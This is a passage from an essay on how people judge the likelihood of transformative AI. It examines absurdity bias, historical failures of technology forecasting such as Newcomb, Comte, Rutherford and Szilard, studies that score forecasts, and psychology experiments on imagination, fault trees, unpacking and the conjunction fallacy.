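A reader objected that worrying about an AI that invents advanced nanotechnology is like worrying that a bridge will speed up its traffic a million times. Bensinger answered that he was addressing people who have no confident objection to such scenarios and give them roughly a 10% chance, but act as if it were 0.1%. The reader replied that rules of thumb such as "new technologies always plateau" would lead to a probability far below 10%, and he suspected that many who say 10% privately believe much less. If the reader is right, these people are relying on an unstated base rate, and Bensinger has mistaken ordinary doubt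 for a fault in their thinking.

### When it is reasonable to dismiss a claim

Nobody can investigate every strange idea. An interviewer who wrote about Yudkowsky for Scientific American said he was always astonished by smart people who believe things he finds preposterous. His other example was a geneticist who believes that Jesus rose from the dead. The interviewer presumably has no duty to spend a lifetime studying either man's beliefs.

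Alexander took up the problem in *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition* (2022), after a reader criticised him for mocking Neom, a Saudi plan for a skyscraper as tall as One World Trade Center and as long as Ireland. He replied that every argument rests on a judgement of absurdity somewhere. He could calculate that the building would cost ten times its budget, but that assumes the Saudis can't build ten times more cheaply than anyone else. He could check their past projects, but that assumes they aren't hiding amazing construction technology. People have to question some assumptions to avoid being closed-minded, but they would never finish if they questioned them all.

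In a conversation, Alexander suggests stopping at the first level where the other person agrees that the alternative is absurd. His readers already thought Neom was hopeless, so he could stop at once. The rule forbids mockery when people disagree and the writer claims to be settling the question. Alexander once looked for rebuttals of a book about extrasensory perception and found only sceptics who laughed at it, so he learned nothing from them. People who take transformative AI seriously likewise learn nothing from someone who laughs at it.

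For private thought, Yudkowsky offers only parts of what he calls a "mediocre answer". One part is to track how often your predictions come true. If events to which you give a 1% chance happen a third of the time, you are dismissing things too soon. A reader of his post calculated how much this habit hurts accuracy. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to every event she calls "absurd", and one in ten of them happens. She gave that event a tenth of the probability she should have. She did slightly better on each of the other nine by giving a 99% chance, rather than 90%, that it wouldn't happen, but those gains multiply to a factor of only 1.1^9, or about 2.4, which doesn't make up for the tenfold loss.

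Alexander also recommends listening when someone you trust asks you to look again, and occasionally checking a belief you feel sure of. Finally, he suggests asking why a claim came to your attention. You can ignore the idea that a random number between one and a million will be 282,058, because nothing singled it out. Neom deserves a little more thought, since a government planned to spend $500 billion on it, and a sceptic has to explain why it would do so if the idea were absurd. (Alexander's explanation is a megalomaniac king and frightened advisers.) By this test, someone who doubts that transformative AI is coming should be able to explain why well-informed people expect it, perhaps by pointing to salesmanship or too much science fiction. Alexander dislikes this method because it comes close to Bulverism, which means explaining why opponents believe something instead of showing that it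 is false.

### What would show that doubters are not missing anything

Telling people that they disagree because they have not read enough is also Bulverism, unless the speaker can say what would prove the claim wrong. If agreement is the only accepted sign of understanding, no informed doubter can count as evidence against the claim. Yudkowsky knew that people dislike hearing this claim, and warned speakers not to hint that they are a dozen steps ahead of their audience. He was worried about sounding condescending, but the more serious problem is that the speaker may be mistaken and have no way of noticing.

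Doubters can also accuse their opponents of lacking background knowledge. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021) summarises a talk in which the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell listed five fallacies about AI progress. One is to assume a continuity between what a chess computer does and what a person does. Others are to think that intelligence goes on entirely inside the brain, and that it can exist in a pure form, independent of the limitations and goals of a particular kind of creature. Mitchell's objections to these assumptions are also counter-intuitive, and they come from research that most people have never read. Her followers could tell followers of Yudkowsky to study cognitive science with as much justification as they could be told to read Yudkowsky's blog.

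If believers want the claim that sceptics lack background knowledge to be testable, they have to name the missing ideas in advance and say how to recognise someone who understands them, without asking whether that person agrees. A sceptic might, for instance, have to explain the village idiot diagram and the galaxy argument well enough to satisfy Yudkowsky and Karnofsky. Believers can't then add new ideas each time a sceptic has learned the required ones. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves require fairly little background. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, they tell readers that evaluating the book's arguments doesn't require the mathematics behind their notions of prediction and steering.

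Once the relevant ideas are specified, missing background knowledge fails as an explanation if people who pass a test on them make the same forecasts as otherwise similar people who don't know them, or forecast no more accurately. Surveys of how well AI experts know the main safety concepts can partly check this. One doubter who knows the ideas, such as Hofstadter, wouldn't refute the explanation, because a claim about most doubters allows for exceptions, but a large group of them would. An experiment that taught people the ideas would have to assign the lessons at random, so that enthusiasts did not select themselves.

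## What past failures to foresee technology show

A few famous mistakes are the basis for both Clarke's theory of failed predictions and Yudkowsky's claim that people who called future technologies absurd would have done better to say "I don't know". The best known are Simon Newcomb's about flight, Auguste Comte's about the stars and Ernest Rutherford's about atomic energy. Enough records survive to show what people knew at the time and whether each forecaster knew it.

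### Newcomb on powered flight

Newcomb ruled out flight only with the materials and engines of his own day, although people remember him for saying it was impossible. His article on the flying machine came out on 22 October 1903, according to Today in Science History, eight weeks before the Wright brothers' first powered flight. In it he called it "quite likely" that the 20th century would reveal natural forces that could carry people between continents faster than any bird. "We want a great discovery, not a great invention," he wrote in the version he reprinted in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906), more than two years after the Wrights first flew.

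Newcomb's main argument was about size. If an inventor doubles every dimension of a flying machine, its weight rises eightfold (2³) but the area of its wings only fourfold (2²), so each square foot of wing has to hold up twice as much. A machine the size of a watch might carry a button around the room, but he doubted that a scaled-up copy could ever carry a man. He also asked how anyone would land. By his estimate, a flat wing ten feet square might need a speed of a few hundred feet per second to support a man, and a pilot who slowed down to stop would fall.

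Glider pilots had already solved the landing problem. Otto Lilienthal made about two thousand glides in Germany in the 1890s. Octave Chanute, the engineer who influenced the Wrights and surveyed the state of flight for Popular Science Monthly (1904), had described the glider builders' work in an 1894 book. Lift rises with the area of the wing and with the square of the speed, so a wing five times as large needs less than half the speed to produce the same lift. The Wrights' machine had about 500 square feet of wing and flew at roughly 30 miles an hour.

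Newcomb discusses Samuel Langley, Hiram Maxim and Alexander Graham Bell, but not Lilienthal, Chanute or the Wrights. He also considers only steam and electric power, although Langley's machine, whose failure prompted the article, had a petrol engine. He seems to have lacked background knowledge.

Newcomb also reasoned badly from what he did know. Bell had pointed out that a larger machine need not keep the design of a smaller one. Newcomb agreed, and said that his scaling law applied only to machines built on the same model. Yet he concluded that his case against flight was about as complete as the demonstration of any physical fact could be. He also knew that Maxim had built a machine that lifted itself off its track, but he took the fact that Maxim had not followed this up as evidence against flight. Chanute's book might have taught Newcomb how a flying machine could land, but it might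 not have changed his mind.

### Comte on the composition of stars

Comte wrote in 1835 that people could work out the shapes, distances, sizes and movements of the stars but would never find out what stars were made of. *Comte's Bad Prediction*, from the American Institute of Physics, quotes his reasoning that astronomers can only look at stars and so cannot answer any question that looking does not settle.

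The German optician Joseph Fraunhofer had already passed starlight through a prism in 1814 and again in 1823, and had seen dark lines in the spectrum. The lines differed between Sirius and Betelgeuse, though both stars shared some of them with the Sun. Hearnshaw (2010) remarks in *Auguste Comte's Blunder* that Comte had evidently not read Fraunhofer's papers.

Comte could not have learned from them what stars are made of, because nobody in 1835 knew what the lines meant. In 1859, two years after Comte died, Gustav Kirchhoff matched a pair of lines in sunlight to those of glowing sodium in the laboratory and concluded that the Sun contains sodium. William Huggins and William Miller extended the method to other stars. By 1864 they had reported nine elements in the star Aldebaran, though they were wrong about four of them.

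Comte was therefore wrong mostly because the relevant facts had not yet been discovered. Fraunhofer's papers would have given him reason to be less certain, since they showed that starlight contains more information than he supposed. His premise that astronomers can only look was true enough, but he underestimated how much they could learn by looking.

Astronomers could not measure how much of each element a star contains until the middle of the 20th century. According to Hearnshaw, this required quantum theory, a theory of how atoms lose electrons in hot gas, and better instruments. In 1925 Cecilia Payne estimated the amounts of 18 elements and found that hydrogen and helium far outweigh the rest. She was right, but she doubted the result, possibly because a senior astronomer advised her to.

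### Rutherford and Szilard on atomic energy

On 11 September 1933 Rutherford told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that anyone who looked to the transformation of atoms for power "was talking moonshine". Two days later, *Splitting the Atom* (1933), in New Zealand's Ashburton Guardian, reported that experiments had proved such hopes to be moonshine.

*Advent calendar #23* (2011) reprints the fuller report in the London *Times*, which shows that Rutherford was discussing one method. John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had recently built an accelerator that fired protons at atoms. As Rutherford said, a proton that split a nucleus could release far more energy than it carried, but nuclei repel protons, so very few got in. If a reaction releases a hundred times the energy of the proton that causes it, one proton in a hundred has to cause a reaction for the process to break even.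 The real proportion was far smaller, so his doubt about this method was justified.

Clarke's *Hazards of Prophecy* (1962) faults Rutherford for not considering that physicists might discover a nuclear reaction that released more energy than it took to start. But Rutherford already knew of such reactions. He did not know of one that would set off more reactions like it, as a burning log keeps itself alight.

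Rutherford may not have believed his own failed forecast about nuclear energy. The historian John Jenkin argues that Rutherford saw how neutrons might release this energy but played down the possibility because he dreaded the weapon that would follow. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* also says he feared that people would get hold of this energy before they had learned to live in peace.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled to London, thought of a way round the problem that autumn. In one of his two accounts, according to the BBC's *A Point of View*, the idea came to him as soon as he had read the *Times* report. Neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered the year before, have no charge, so nuclei do not repel them. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each reaction could cause two more. The number of reactions would double each round, reaching about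 10^24 after 80 rounds, and nobody would have to keep firing particles at the material. Szilard saw that this could drive a power station or a bomb.

Clarke wrote of the atomic bomb and the nuclear reactor that "no scientist could ever have predicted them", and that colleagues would have laughed at anyone who did. The first claim is too strong, because Szilard did predict a chain reaction. But he did not predict fission, the splitting of a uranium nucleus into two large pieces, and without it he had no fuel for the reaction. His 1934 patent application relied partly on heavy neutrons, whose existence he only assumed. He suspected that beryllium might supply the extra neutrons, but the reaction he proposed uses up energy. An early draft mentioned uranium and thorium, but he removed that passage. Clarke's claim about colleagues was more accurate. Szilard found little support for a large research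 project, according to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US government history.

In September 1933 Rutherford and Szilard had much the same published facts about the nucleus, so missing background knowledge does little to explain why Rutherford publicly dismissed atomic power while Szilard tried to patent it. Szilard asked what kind of discovery would make it possible, though he couldn't know whether anyone would ever make that discovery.

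By the end of 1938, Leo Szilard had given up on the nuclear chain reaction. In his reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, he describes two weeks of experiments on indium, an element he had hoped neutrons would split. They did not, and on 21 December he wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw his chain-reaction patent. A few weeks later the physicist Eugene Wigner told him that German chemists had split uranium. Szilard realised at once that the fragments should emit neutrons, and he cancelled his letter by telegram. He was the world's best-informed believer in the chain reaction, yet if someone had asked him for a forecast at Christmas 1938, he would have said the idea didn't work.

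When Szilard then warned that uranium might sustain a chain reaction, Enrico Fermi replied "Nuts!" Isidor Rabi, a colleague at Columbia University, asked Fermi what he meant by a "remote possibility", and Fermi said 10%. Rabi objected that 10% is not remote if people may die of it. Szilard recalled that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility, while Szilard thought it meant taking precautions. Bensinger's toll bridge example illustrates the same confusion.

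In *Justifiable Erroneous Scientific Pessimism* (2013), Yudkowsky accepts that Fermi's 10% estimate may have been reasonable, even though Fermi ran the first chain reaction himself less than four years later, because every practical route to the bomb may have depended on how much uranium-235 happened to be left in the Earth. He could think of only one other case of wrong but reasonable scientific pessimism, Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Sun, which failed because nobody yet knew about nuclear reactions. His readers suggested others, including crystals one atom thick, which theory seemed to forbid until physicists isolated graphene in 2004.

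### Forecasts that came too early

Experts have also confidently predicted that AI would advance decades sooner than it did. In *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important mathematical theorem. The chess prediction came true about thirty years late. In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), Simon predicted that machines would be capable of any work a man can do within twenty years. In *Computation* (1967), Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, expected the problem of creating artificial intelligence to be largely solved within a generation.

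These men knew more about AI than almost anyone alive, so teaching them what was already known about it would not have corrected their mistake. Nobody yet knew how much computing power and learned knowledge it takes to see, speak and use common sense. Comte had also lacked facts that nobody had discovered, but this made him too pessimistic about what was possible rather than too optimistic.

Critics of Simon and Minsky's AI forecasts had a mixed record. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus compared AI to alchemy in 1965 and mocked chess programs, and a chess program beat him two years later. But he was right to distrust their dates.

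Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made a different kind of mistake by expecting too much of software, because he lacked background knowledge about radiology. In 2016 he told an audience in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, because software would do better than them within five years, or possibly ten. Five years later hospitals still needed radiologists, who also carry out procedures and advise other doctors. Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the reading of images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

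Simon and Newell correctly predicted that a computer would become the best chess player, but they were wrong about the date by thirty years. An error that large matters little to someone who only wants to know whether a technology is possible, but it is serious for a government, a student choosing a career, or anyone scoring a forecast that included a date.

### Why famous mistakes are a poor sample

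Yudkowsky and the philosopher Toby Ord have both cited Rutherford and Fermi to argue that experts can miss a technology that is about to arrive. Michael Aird's reply, *Failures in technology forecasting* (2020), points out that judging Fermi's 10% estimate would take a larger set of his predictions, chosen without regard to whether they failed.

Books and blogs mention Newcomb for doubting powered flight because the Wrights flew, and they ignore the people who correctly dismissed hundreds of other machines. Suppose experts call 1,000 proposals absurd and 20 of them work. If writers later retell half of the successes but only one in 200 of the failures, a reader will come across 10 proposals that worked and about 5 that didn't. The reader may conclude that two thirds of "absurd" ideas succeed, when only 2% do.

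Collections of AI hype are also selected for failure, but they collect failed optimistic forecasts rather than failed sceptical ones. They include Simon and Minsky because the dates they predicted passed without the advances they expected. A researcher who said in 1965 that computers would need another thirty years to master chess would be left out, because that forecast was roughly right. So a list of premature forecasts can't show that AI researchers are usually too optimistic, just as the story of Newcomb can't show that sceptics are usually too cautious.

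Famous cases are still some evidence of how often technology surprises people. One reader of *Failures in technology forecasting* suggested imagining a list of the hundred most important inventions. If aeroplanes and nuclear weapons are both on it, and both took nearly everybody by surprise, then at least 2% of the list did. This is a good reason to take surprises seriously, but 2% is only a minimum, and the argument doesn't show how often people expected an important invention that never came.

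Another reader worried that anyone can find an excuse for a failed forecast, such as that Rutherford was only talking about protons, that Fermi gave a chain reaction a 10% chance, or that Newcomb left room for new discoveries. That worry is reasonable, but critics may also make an old statement sound more foolish than it was. Readers of Yudkowsky's 2013 post argued at length about Mortimer Taube, an expert on information retrieval who wrote in 1960 that machines could not play chess. One of them checked the source and argued that Taube never denied that a machine could choose good moves. On this reading, he meant that a machine could not experience the game as a player does, which no chess result can refute.

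### Studies that score whole sets of forecasts

A fairer method is to score every forecast on an old list. Richard Albright did this in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), using 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely by the end of the century in *The Year 2000* (1967). A panel of judges found that fewer than half had arrived in time. The share was about 80% in computing and communications, and below 50% in every other field. Albright attributed the difference to long, steady improvements in the cost and performance of electronics, which forecasters could extrapolate.

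Kahn and Wiener were serious professionals, and Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, calls their book one of the most famous and respected works of its kind. Their record is evidence that experts can expect too much as well as too little. But their list of forecasts included only things they thought likely, so it could not show what they had failed to imagine.

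In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013), Shannon Fye and colleagues scored several hundred forecasts from many sources. Forecasters dated events too late about as often as too early. If doubters generally lacked the nerve or the imagination to see what was coming, one would expect dates to be too late much more often. Short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. Quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, were better than expert opinion at predicting when something would happen, but experts were better at predicting whether it would happen at all. As in Albright's study, forecasts about computers were more accurate than most.

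*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third, whatever year they were made, put it 15 to 25 years away. The paper also reported that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, which would suggest that knowing the field doesn't help. Katja Grace of AI Impacts found in 2016 that this second result came from a spreadsheet error. The data did not divide people into experts and non-experts, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The clustering around 20 years is still a reason to suspect that many people chose a date near enough to interest others but far enough away that they wouldn't be embarrassed if they were wrong.

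To find out whether people who make bold long-range forecasts have a bad record, Karnofsky paid the consultancy Arb Research to find and score predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Robert Heinlein and Arthur C. Clarke. He reported the results in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022). Of 458 predictions, the scorers marked 171 right, 218 wrong and 69 ambiguous or near misses. Excluding the last group, Clarke was right 47% of the time, Asimov 44% and Heinlein 32%.

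The programmer Dan Luu reached a much harsher verdict the same year in *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*. He scored a different group, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions he rated 7% accurate. He thought the worst forecasters applied one big idea, such as the steady improvement of computers, to every subject, while the better ones knew their particular subject in detail.

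Luu and Karnofsky could disagree so widely partly because a percentage of correct predictions means little by itself. A forecaster can score well by predicting that people will still eat bread in 2050, while one who is right about a third of the time on things nobody else expected may be brilliant. A useful score must account for how likely each prediction looked when the forecaster made it, but science fiction writers seldom gave probabilities. Karnofsky also thought their offhand predictions were a poor guide to the accuracy of forecasts of transformative AI, which rest on much more careful work.

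### Whether "absurd" does worse than "I don't know"

Yudkowsky wrote in *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias* that the absurdity heuristic has done "worse than maximum entropy", which for a yes-or-no question means worse than giving each answer 50%. A reader objected that this is probably true of absurd-sounding things that happened, but probably false of all the predictions people made in 1900 taken together.

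The log score makes the claim testable. It penalises a forecast by minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so lower is better. If a share *q* of absurd-sounding claims come true and a forecaster gives each of them probability *p*, her average penalty is

−*q* ln *p* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*)

A forecast of 50% receives a penalty of 0.69 whether or not the claim comes true. The table gives the penalty for other forecasts under three assumptions about *q*. The last column gives the share of such claims that would have to come true before 50% became the better forecast.

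| Probability given to each "absurd" claim | Penalty if 2% come true | Penalty if 10% come true | Penalty if 30% come true | Share at which 50% becomes the better forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.76 | 27% |
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.47 | 1.39 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 0.14 | 0.69 | 2.07 | 10% |
| 0.01% | 0.18 | 0.92 | 2.76 | 7.5% |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | – |

If one absurd-sounding claim in ten comes true, a person who means 1% when she says "absurd" is overconfident, but her forecasts still score much better than "I don't know". They would score worse only if she gave such claims less than about one chance in a thousand.

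That threshold depends heavily on the assumed 10%. If 20% of the claims come true, dismissing them scores worse than a 50% forecast when dismissal means giving each claim less than about one chance in 28. If only 5% come true, the threshold falls to about one in a million. At 2%, every forecast in the table beats 50% by a wide margin. The scored lists don't provide the right figure, because they consist of forecasts that somebody believed. Fewer than half of Kahn and Wiener's "very likely" innovations arrived on time, so it would be surprising if close to half of the absurd-sounding claims came true.

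Yudkowsky's claim is most plausible for people who mean "never" literally. A forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens gets an infinite penalty, which no number of correct dismissals can offset. Comte came close to giving zero probability. But strong language doesn't reliably show what probability someone has in mind, as Rabi discovered when he asked Fermi for a number.

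"I don't know" doesn't always mean 50%. Someone in 1900 who didn't know which of a hundred possible machines would dominate transport in 2000, and treated them all as equally likely, would give each a 1% chance. A sceptic who gave the aeroplane 1% would be doing no worse than that person.

Confident predictions that a technology will arrive can also score worse than a forecast of 50%. If Kahn and Wiener meant 90% by "very likely" and 45% of the innovations they predicted arrived, their average logarithmic penalty was 1.31, nearly twice the penalty for saying 50% every time. In computing and communications, where about 80% arrived, the penalty for the same 90% forecasts would have been only 0.54.

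## Experiments on whether imagining an event changes its judged probability

Old forecasts show that experts missed some technologies, but not whether this was because they couldn't picture them. Experiments can test the effect of imagination more directly. A psychologist randomly assigns people to two groups, gives both groups the same facts, asks only one to imagine an event, and compares the probabilities they give. A clear difference between the groups is then probably due to the imagining and not to what they knew.

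### Imagining an outcome

In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 undergraduates to imagine the result of the 1976 US presidential election before it took place. Students who imagined Jimmy Carter winning rated his victory more likely than did students who imagined Gerald Ford winning. Carter's eventual win doesn't justify the first group's higher estimates, because imagining his victory gave them no evidence about how people would vote.

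In Carroll's second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined either a good or a bad season for the previous year's college football champions. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major bowl game, a prestigious match at the end of the season. The two groups' predictions of the team's record showed no such effect.

Psychologists already knew that people who explain a hypothetical event come to expect it more, and some thought this happened because explaining an event makes people think of causes for it. Carroll asked some of his students to both imagine and explain the event, and their answers were no different from those of students who only imagined it. He attributed the effect of imagining to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. His result doesn't quite rule out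 the explanation based on causes, because someone who imagines Carter winning probably thinks of reasons for it without being asked.

The effect also appears in many other settings. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) describes an experiment in which people read psychiatric patients' case histories and explained why a patient might later have contributed to the Peace Corps. Explaining this event made them think it more likely, even though they knew it was hypothetical. In another experiment, people who had explained why a social theory might be true remained more confident in it a week later.

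### Outcomes that are hard to imagine

If people judge probability by ease of imagining, then trying to imagine something difficult should make it seem less likely. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues tested this in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (2012, reprint of a 1985 study) by telling students about a disease that was supposedly spreading on their campus. Some students read about symptoms that were easy to picture, such as headaches and muscle aches, while others read about symptoms that were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver and a vague sense of disorientation. Students who imagined having the easy symptoms thought they were more likely to catch the disease than students who had only read about them. Among students given the hard symptoms, those who tried to imagine the disease thought they were less likely to catch it than those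 who had only read about it.

This experiment is the closest to the problem of imagining transformative AI. It suggests that if a sceptic is asked to picture a world transformed by AI and nothing comes to mind, she may end up more doubtful than if she had just heard the claim.

Being able to picture an inflamed liver does not change a student's chance of catching a disease that causes one, so the students who lowered their estimates were reasoning badly.

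*The availability heuristic revisited* describes a small experiment, with 28 undergraduates, on whether people judge how common something is by how easy it feels to recall examples. The students recalled examples and then estimated how common they were. Those who believed that an irrelevant feature of the situation was making recall easier gave the lowest estimates, and those who believed it was making recall harder gave the highest. They seem to have corrected for the supposed effect, which they would have had no reason to do unless they were relying on how easy recall felt. The result also means that people can discount the feeling when they think they know its source.

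### When the effect appears and when it fails

Derek Koehler reviewed these studies in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991) and proposed a different mechanism. To imagine or explain an outcome, people temporarily assume that it is true and ask how well it accounts for what they know. While assuming this, they look for different evidence, interpret it differently and neglect the alternatives. On his account, any task that makes people treat a hypothesis as true should raise their confidence in it, whether or not they imagine it vividly.

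The effect should then shrink when people are reminded of the alternatives, and it does. Hirt and Markman report that several earlier experiments reduced it by asking people to explain the opposite outcome as well. In their own three experiments, explaining any other plausible outcome, not just the opposite one, led people to think of further possibilities that nobody had mentioned and made their estimates less biased. How well this worked depended on how plausible people found the alternative. Explaining an alternative may therefore do little for those who most need to consider it, such as a sceptic who finds transformative AI absurd or an enthusiast who finds it absurd that progress could stall.

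Emotion matters too, at least for events in people's own lives. In *Get Real*, Szpunar and Schacter (2013) had 30 students list people, places and objects they knew, then combined these at random into 90 prompts. For each prompt, the students were told to imagine a new pleasant, unpleasant or neutral event that might happen to them within five years. The next day they imagined half of the events four times and the other half once, then rated how plausible each event was on a scale from 1 to 5.

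Imagining an event four times instead of once raised its average plausibility rating from 2.47 to 2.81 for pleasant events and from 2.27 to 2.77 for unpleasant ones. For neutral events the rating rose only from 2.66 to 2.79, which could easily have been chance. The students rated emotional events less plausible than neutral ones after imagining them once, but rated all three kinds about the same after four times. Students whose plausibility ratings rose more also tended to report larger increases in arousal (a correlation of 0.59), ease of imagining (0.42) and detail (0.38). With only 30 students, these correlations are imprecise, and they don't show which of the three caused the change.

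These students rated the plausibility, not the probability, of meetings with people they knew. If the result carries over to public events, repeated telling would make a frightening or thrilling future seem more plausible by a larger margin than it would a dull one.

### Causes missing from a list

A person may also fail to think of some of the ways an event could happen. A fault tree is a diagram that divides a failure into its possible causes. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 2012, a reprint of their 1978 study) used one for a car that won't start. It had branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems and mischief, plus one for "all other problems". Some people saw the whole tree, while others saw it with three branches missing. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 failures each branch would account for. The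 instructions warned that the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility.

People who noticed what was missing should have moved its whole share to "all other problems". Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, give the results for students and for professional mechanics with about 15 years of experience on average:

| Cause | Students, full tree (93 people) | Students, pruned tree (29) | Mechanics, full tree (13) | Mechanics, pruned tree (16) |
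|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26% | 43% | 41% | 48% |
| Fuel system | 19% | 31% | 10% | 23% |
| Other engine problems | 8% | 12% | 5% | 7% |
| Starting system | 20% | – | 11% | – |
| Ignition system | 14% | – | 25% | – |
| Mischief | 5% | – | 3% | – |
| All other problems | 8% | 14% | 6% | 22% |
| What "all other problems" should have been | | 47% | | 44% |

The missing branches had accounted for about 39% of failures in the students' estimates. With those branches removed, only 6 of the 39 percentage points moved to "all other problems", and the rest went to the causes still shown. Another 26 students saw a tree without the battery, fuel and engine branches. They put 23% of failures under "all other problems", when the figure should have been 61%.

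In Slovic and colleagues' own figures, the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share to "all other problems", against 16% for students who saw the same pruned tree. Slovic and colleagues therefore seem a little harsh in describing the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. The groups of mechanics were small, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also reports that people who knew more about the subject came closer to the right adjustment and still fell short.

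The mechanics' mistake was a reasoning failure, since professional mechanics know that ignition systems can fail even when a diagram doesn't mention it. The difference between mechanics and students suggests that background knowledge also helps. A lecture on how AI could change the world might therefore improve the forecasts even of people who already know most of its contents, by reminding them of possibilities they would otherwise overlook.

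Other explanations of the result reflect less badly on people's reasoning. People may have assumed that anyone who draws a diagram includes the important causes, or they may have been unsure which branch a given fault belonged to. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested both explanations alongside availability and found support for availability.

In a follow-up experiment by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, people who saw a pruned fault tree, with some causes left out, also thought a car less likely to fail to start for any reason. Forecasters who can think of only one or two ways for AI to become transformative may likewise underestimate the total probability that it will. Engineers have made this kind of mistake with real machines. The Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama had five emergency systems for cooling the reactor core, but their control cables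 ran close together, and a single fire damaged all five systems.

### Unpacking an event into parts

The fault tree experiment compares one group's answers with another's, not with records of why cars fail to start. It shows that the answers were inconsistent, but not that the people who saw the full tree were right. They may have given too much weight to minor causes because the diagram named them. Fischhoff and colleagues found that a cause seemed more important when they showed it as two branches, although adding detail to the tree generally had small effects.

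Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler built a theory around this in 1994. In their support theory, people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, and two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has some support, *s*, which is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability of *A* rather than *B* is

*s*(*A*) / (*s*(*A*) + *s*(*B*))

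Unpacking *A* means listing its parts. The list reminds people of cases they had overlooked and makes them give more weight to the other cases, so the parts together have at least as much support as *A* had on its own.

Suppose someone assigns a support of 2 to "AI transforms the economy by 2050" and 8 to "it doesn't". Her judged probability is 2/(2+8), or 20%. A friend then lists three ways it could happen, by automating research, office work or factories, and she gives each a support of 1. The probability rises to 3/(3+8), or 27%, though she has learned nothing new. If the friend had instead listed four things that might prevent it, such as a shortage of chips or strict regulation, and she had given each a support of 3, the probability would have fallen from 20% to 2/(2+12), or 14%.

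In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, Stanford students estimated the percentage of American deaths due to different causes. Their average estimate for natural causes was 58%, but when the question listed heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the estimates added up to 73%. The estimate for unnatural causes rose from 32% to a total of 53% when the question listed accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes separately.

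According to the mortality figures in *Facts vs. Fears*, disease caused about 92% of American deaths from disease, accidents, homicide and suicide in the 1970s. Listing specific natural causes therefore made the students' estimates more accurate, while listing specific unnatural causes made them less accurate. Listing the ways something could happen makes people think it more likely, whether or not their first estimate was too low.

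People may offer more for insurance against a vivid part of a risk than against the whole risk. Yudkowsky (2006), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, describes a study in which researchers asked different groups of business students who were about to visit Thailand what they would pay for terrorism insurance. The students offered an average of $17.19 for cover on the flight home, $13.90 for both flights and $7.44 for the complete trip, which included both flights.

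### Adding detail to a story

The conjunction error is to judge two things together more probable than one of them alone. Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's best-known example is Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Yudkowsky reports that 89% of 88 undergraduates thought it more probable that Linda was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller. This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman attribute the error to the representativeness heuristic, in which people judge how probable something is by how well it matches their picture of the person or process involved. Linda sounds like a feminist but not like a bank teller, so adding feminism improves the match.

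Some of the students may have read "bank teller" as "bank teller who isn't a feminist". A bet on die rolls avoids this problem. Tversky and Kahneman told 125 students that a die with four green faces and two red ones would be rolled 20 times, and offered $25 to anyone whose chosen sequence appeared. One option was red-green-red-red-red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green in front. From any starting roll, the shorter sequence has a probability of (1/3)⁴ × 2/3, or 0.82%. The longer one needs another green, which reduces the probability to 0.55%. Yet 65% of the students bet on the longer sequence, presumably because its higher proportion of green better matches the die.

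Tversky and Kahneman found that far fewer people made the conjunction error, judging a specific case more likely than a general one that includes it, when asked how many people out of 100 fitted each description. The equivalent for a forecast would be to imagine 100 possible futures and count those in which the event happens. If a diplomatic crisis occurs in 20 of them, a crisis that follows an invasion can't occur in more than 20.

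Professional forecasters have made the conjunction error too. At a conference in the early 1980s, one group of analysts estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations that year. The second group gave significantly higher probabilities.

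Each analyst saw only one of the questions, so none contradicted himself, and the comparison doesn't show which group was further from the right answer. The story about Poland may have persuaded analysts by its detail. It may also have reminded them of a real possibility that the first group had overlooked, in which case the first group's estimate for any suspension of relations was too low and should have been at least as high as the estimate for the story.

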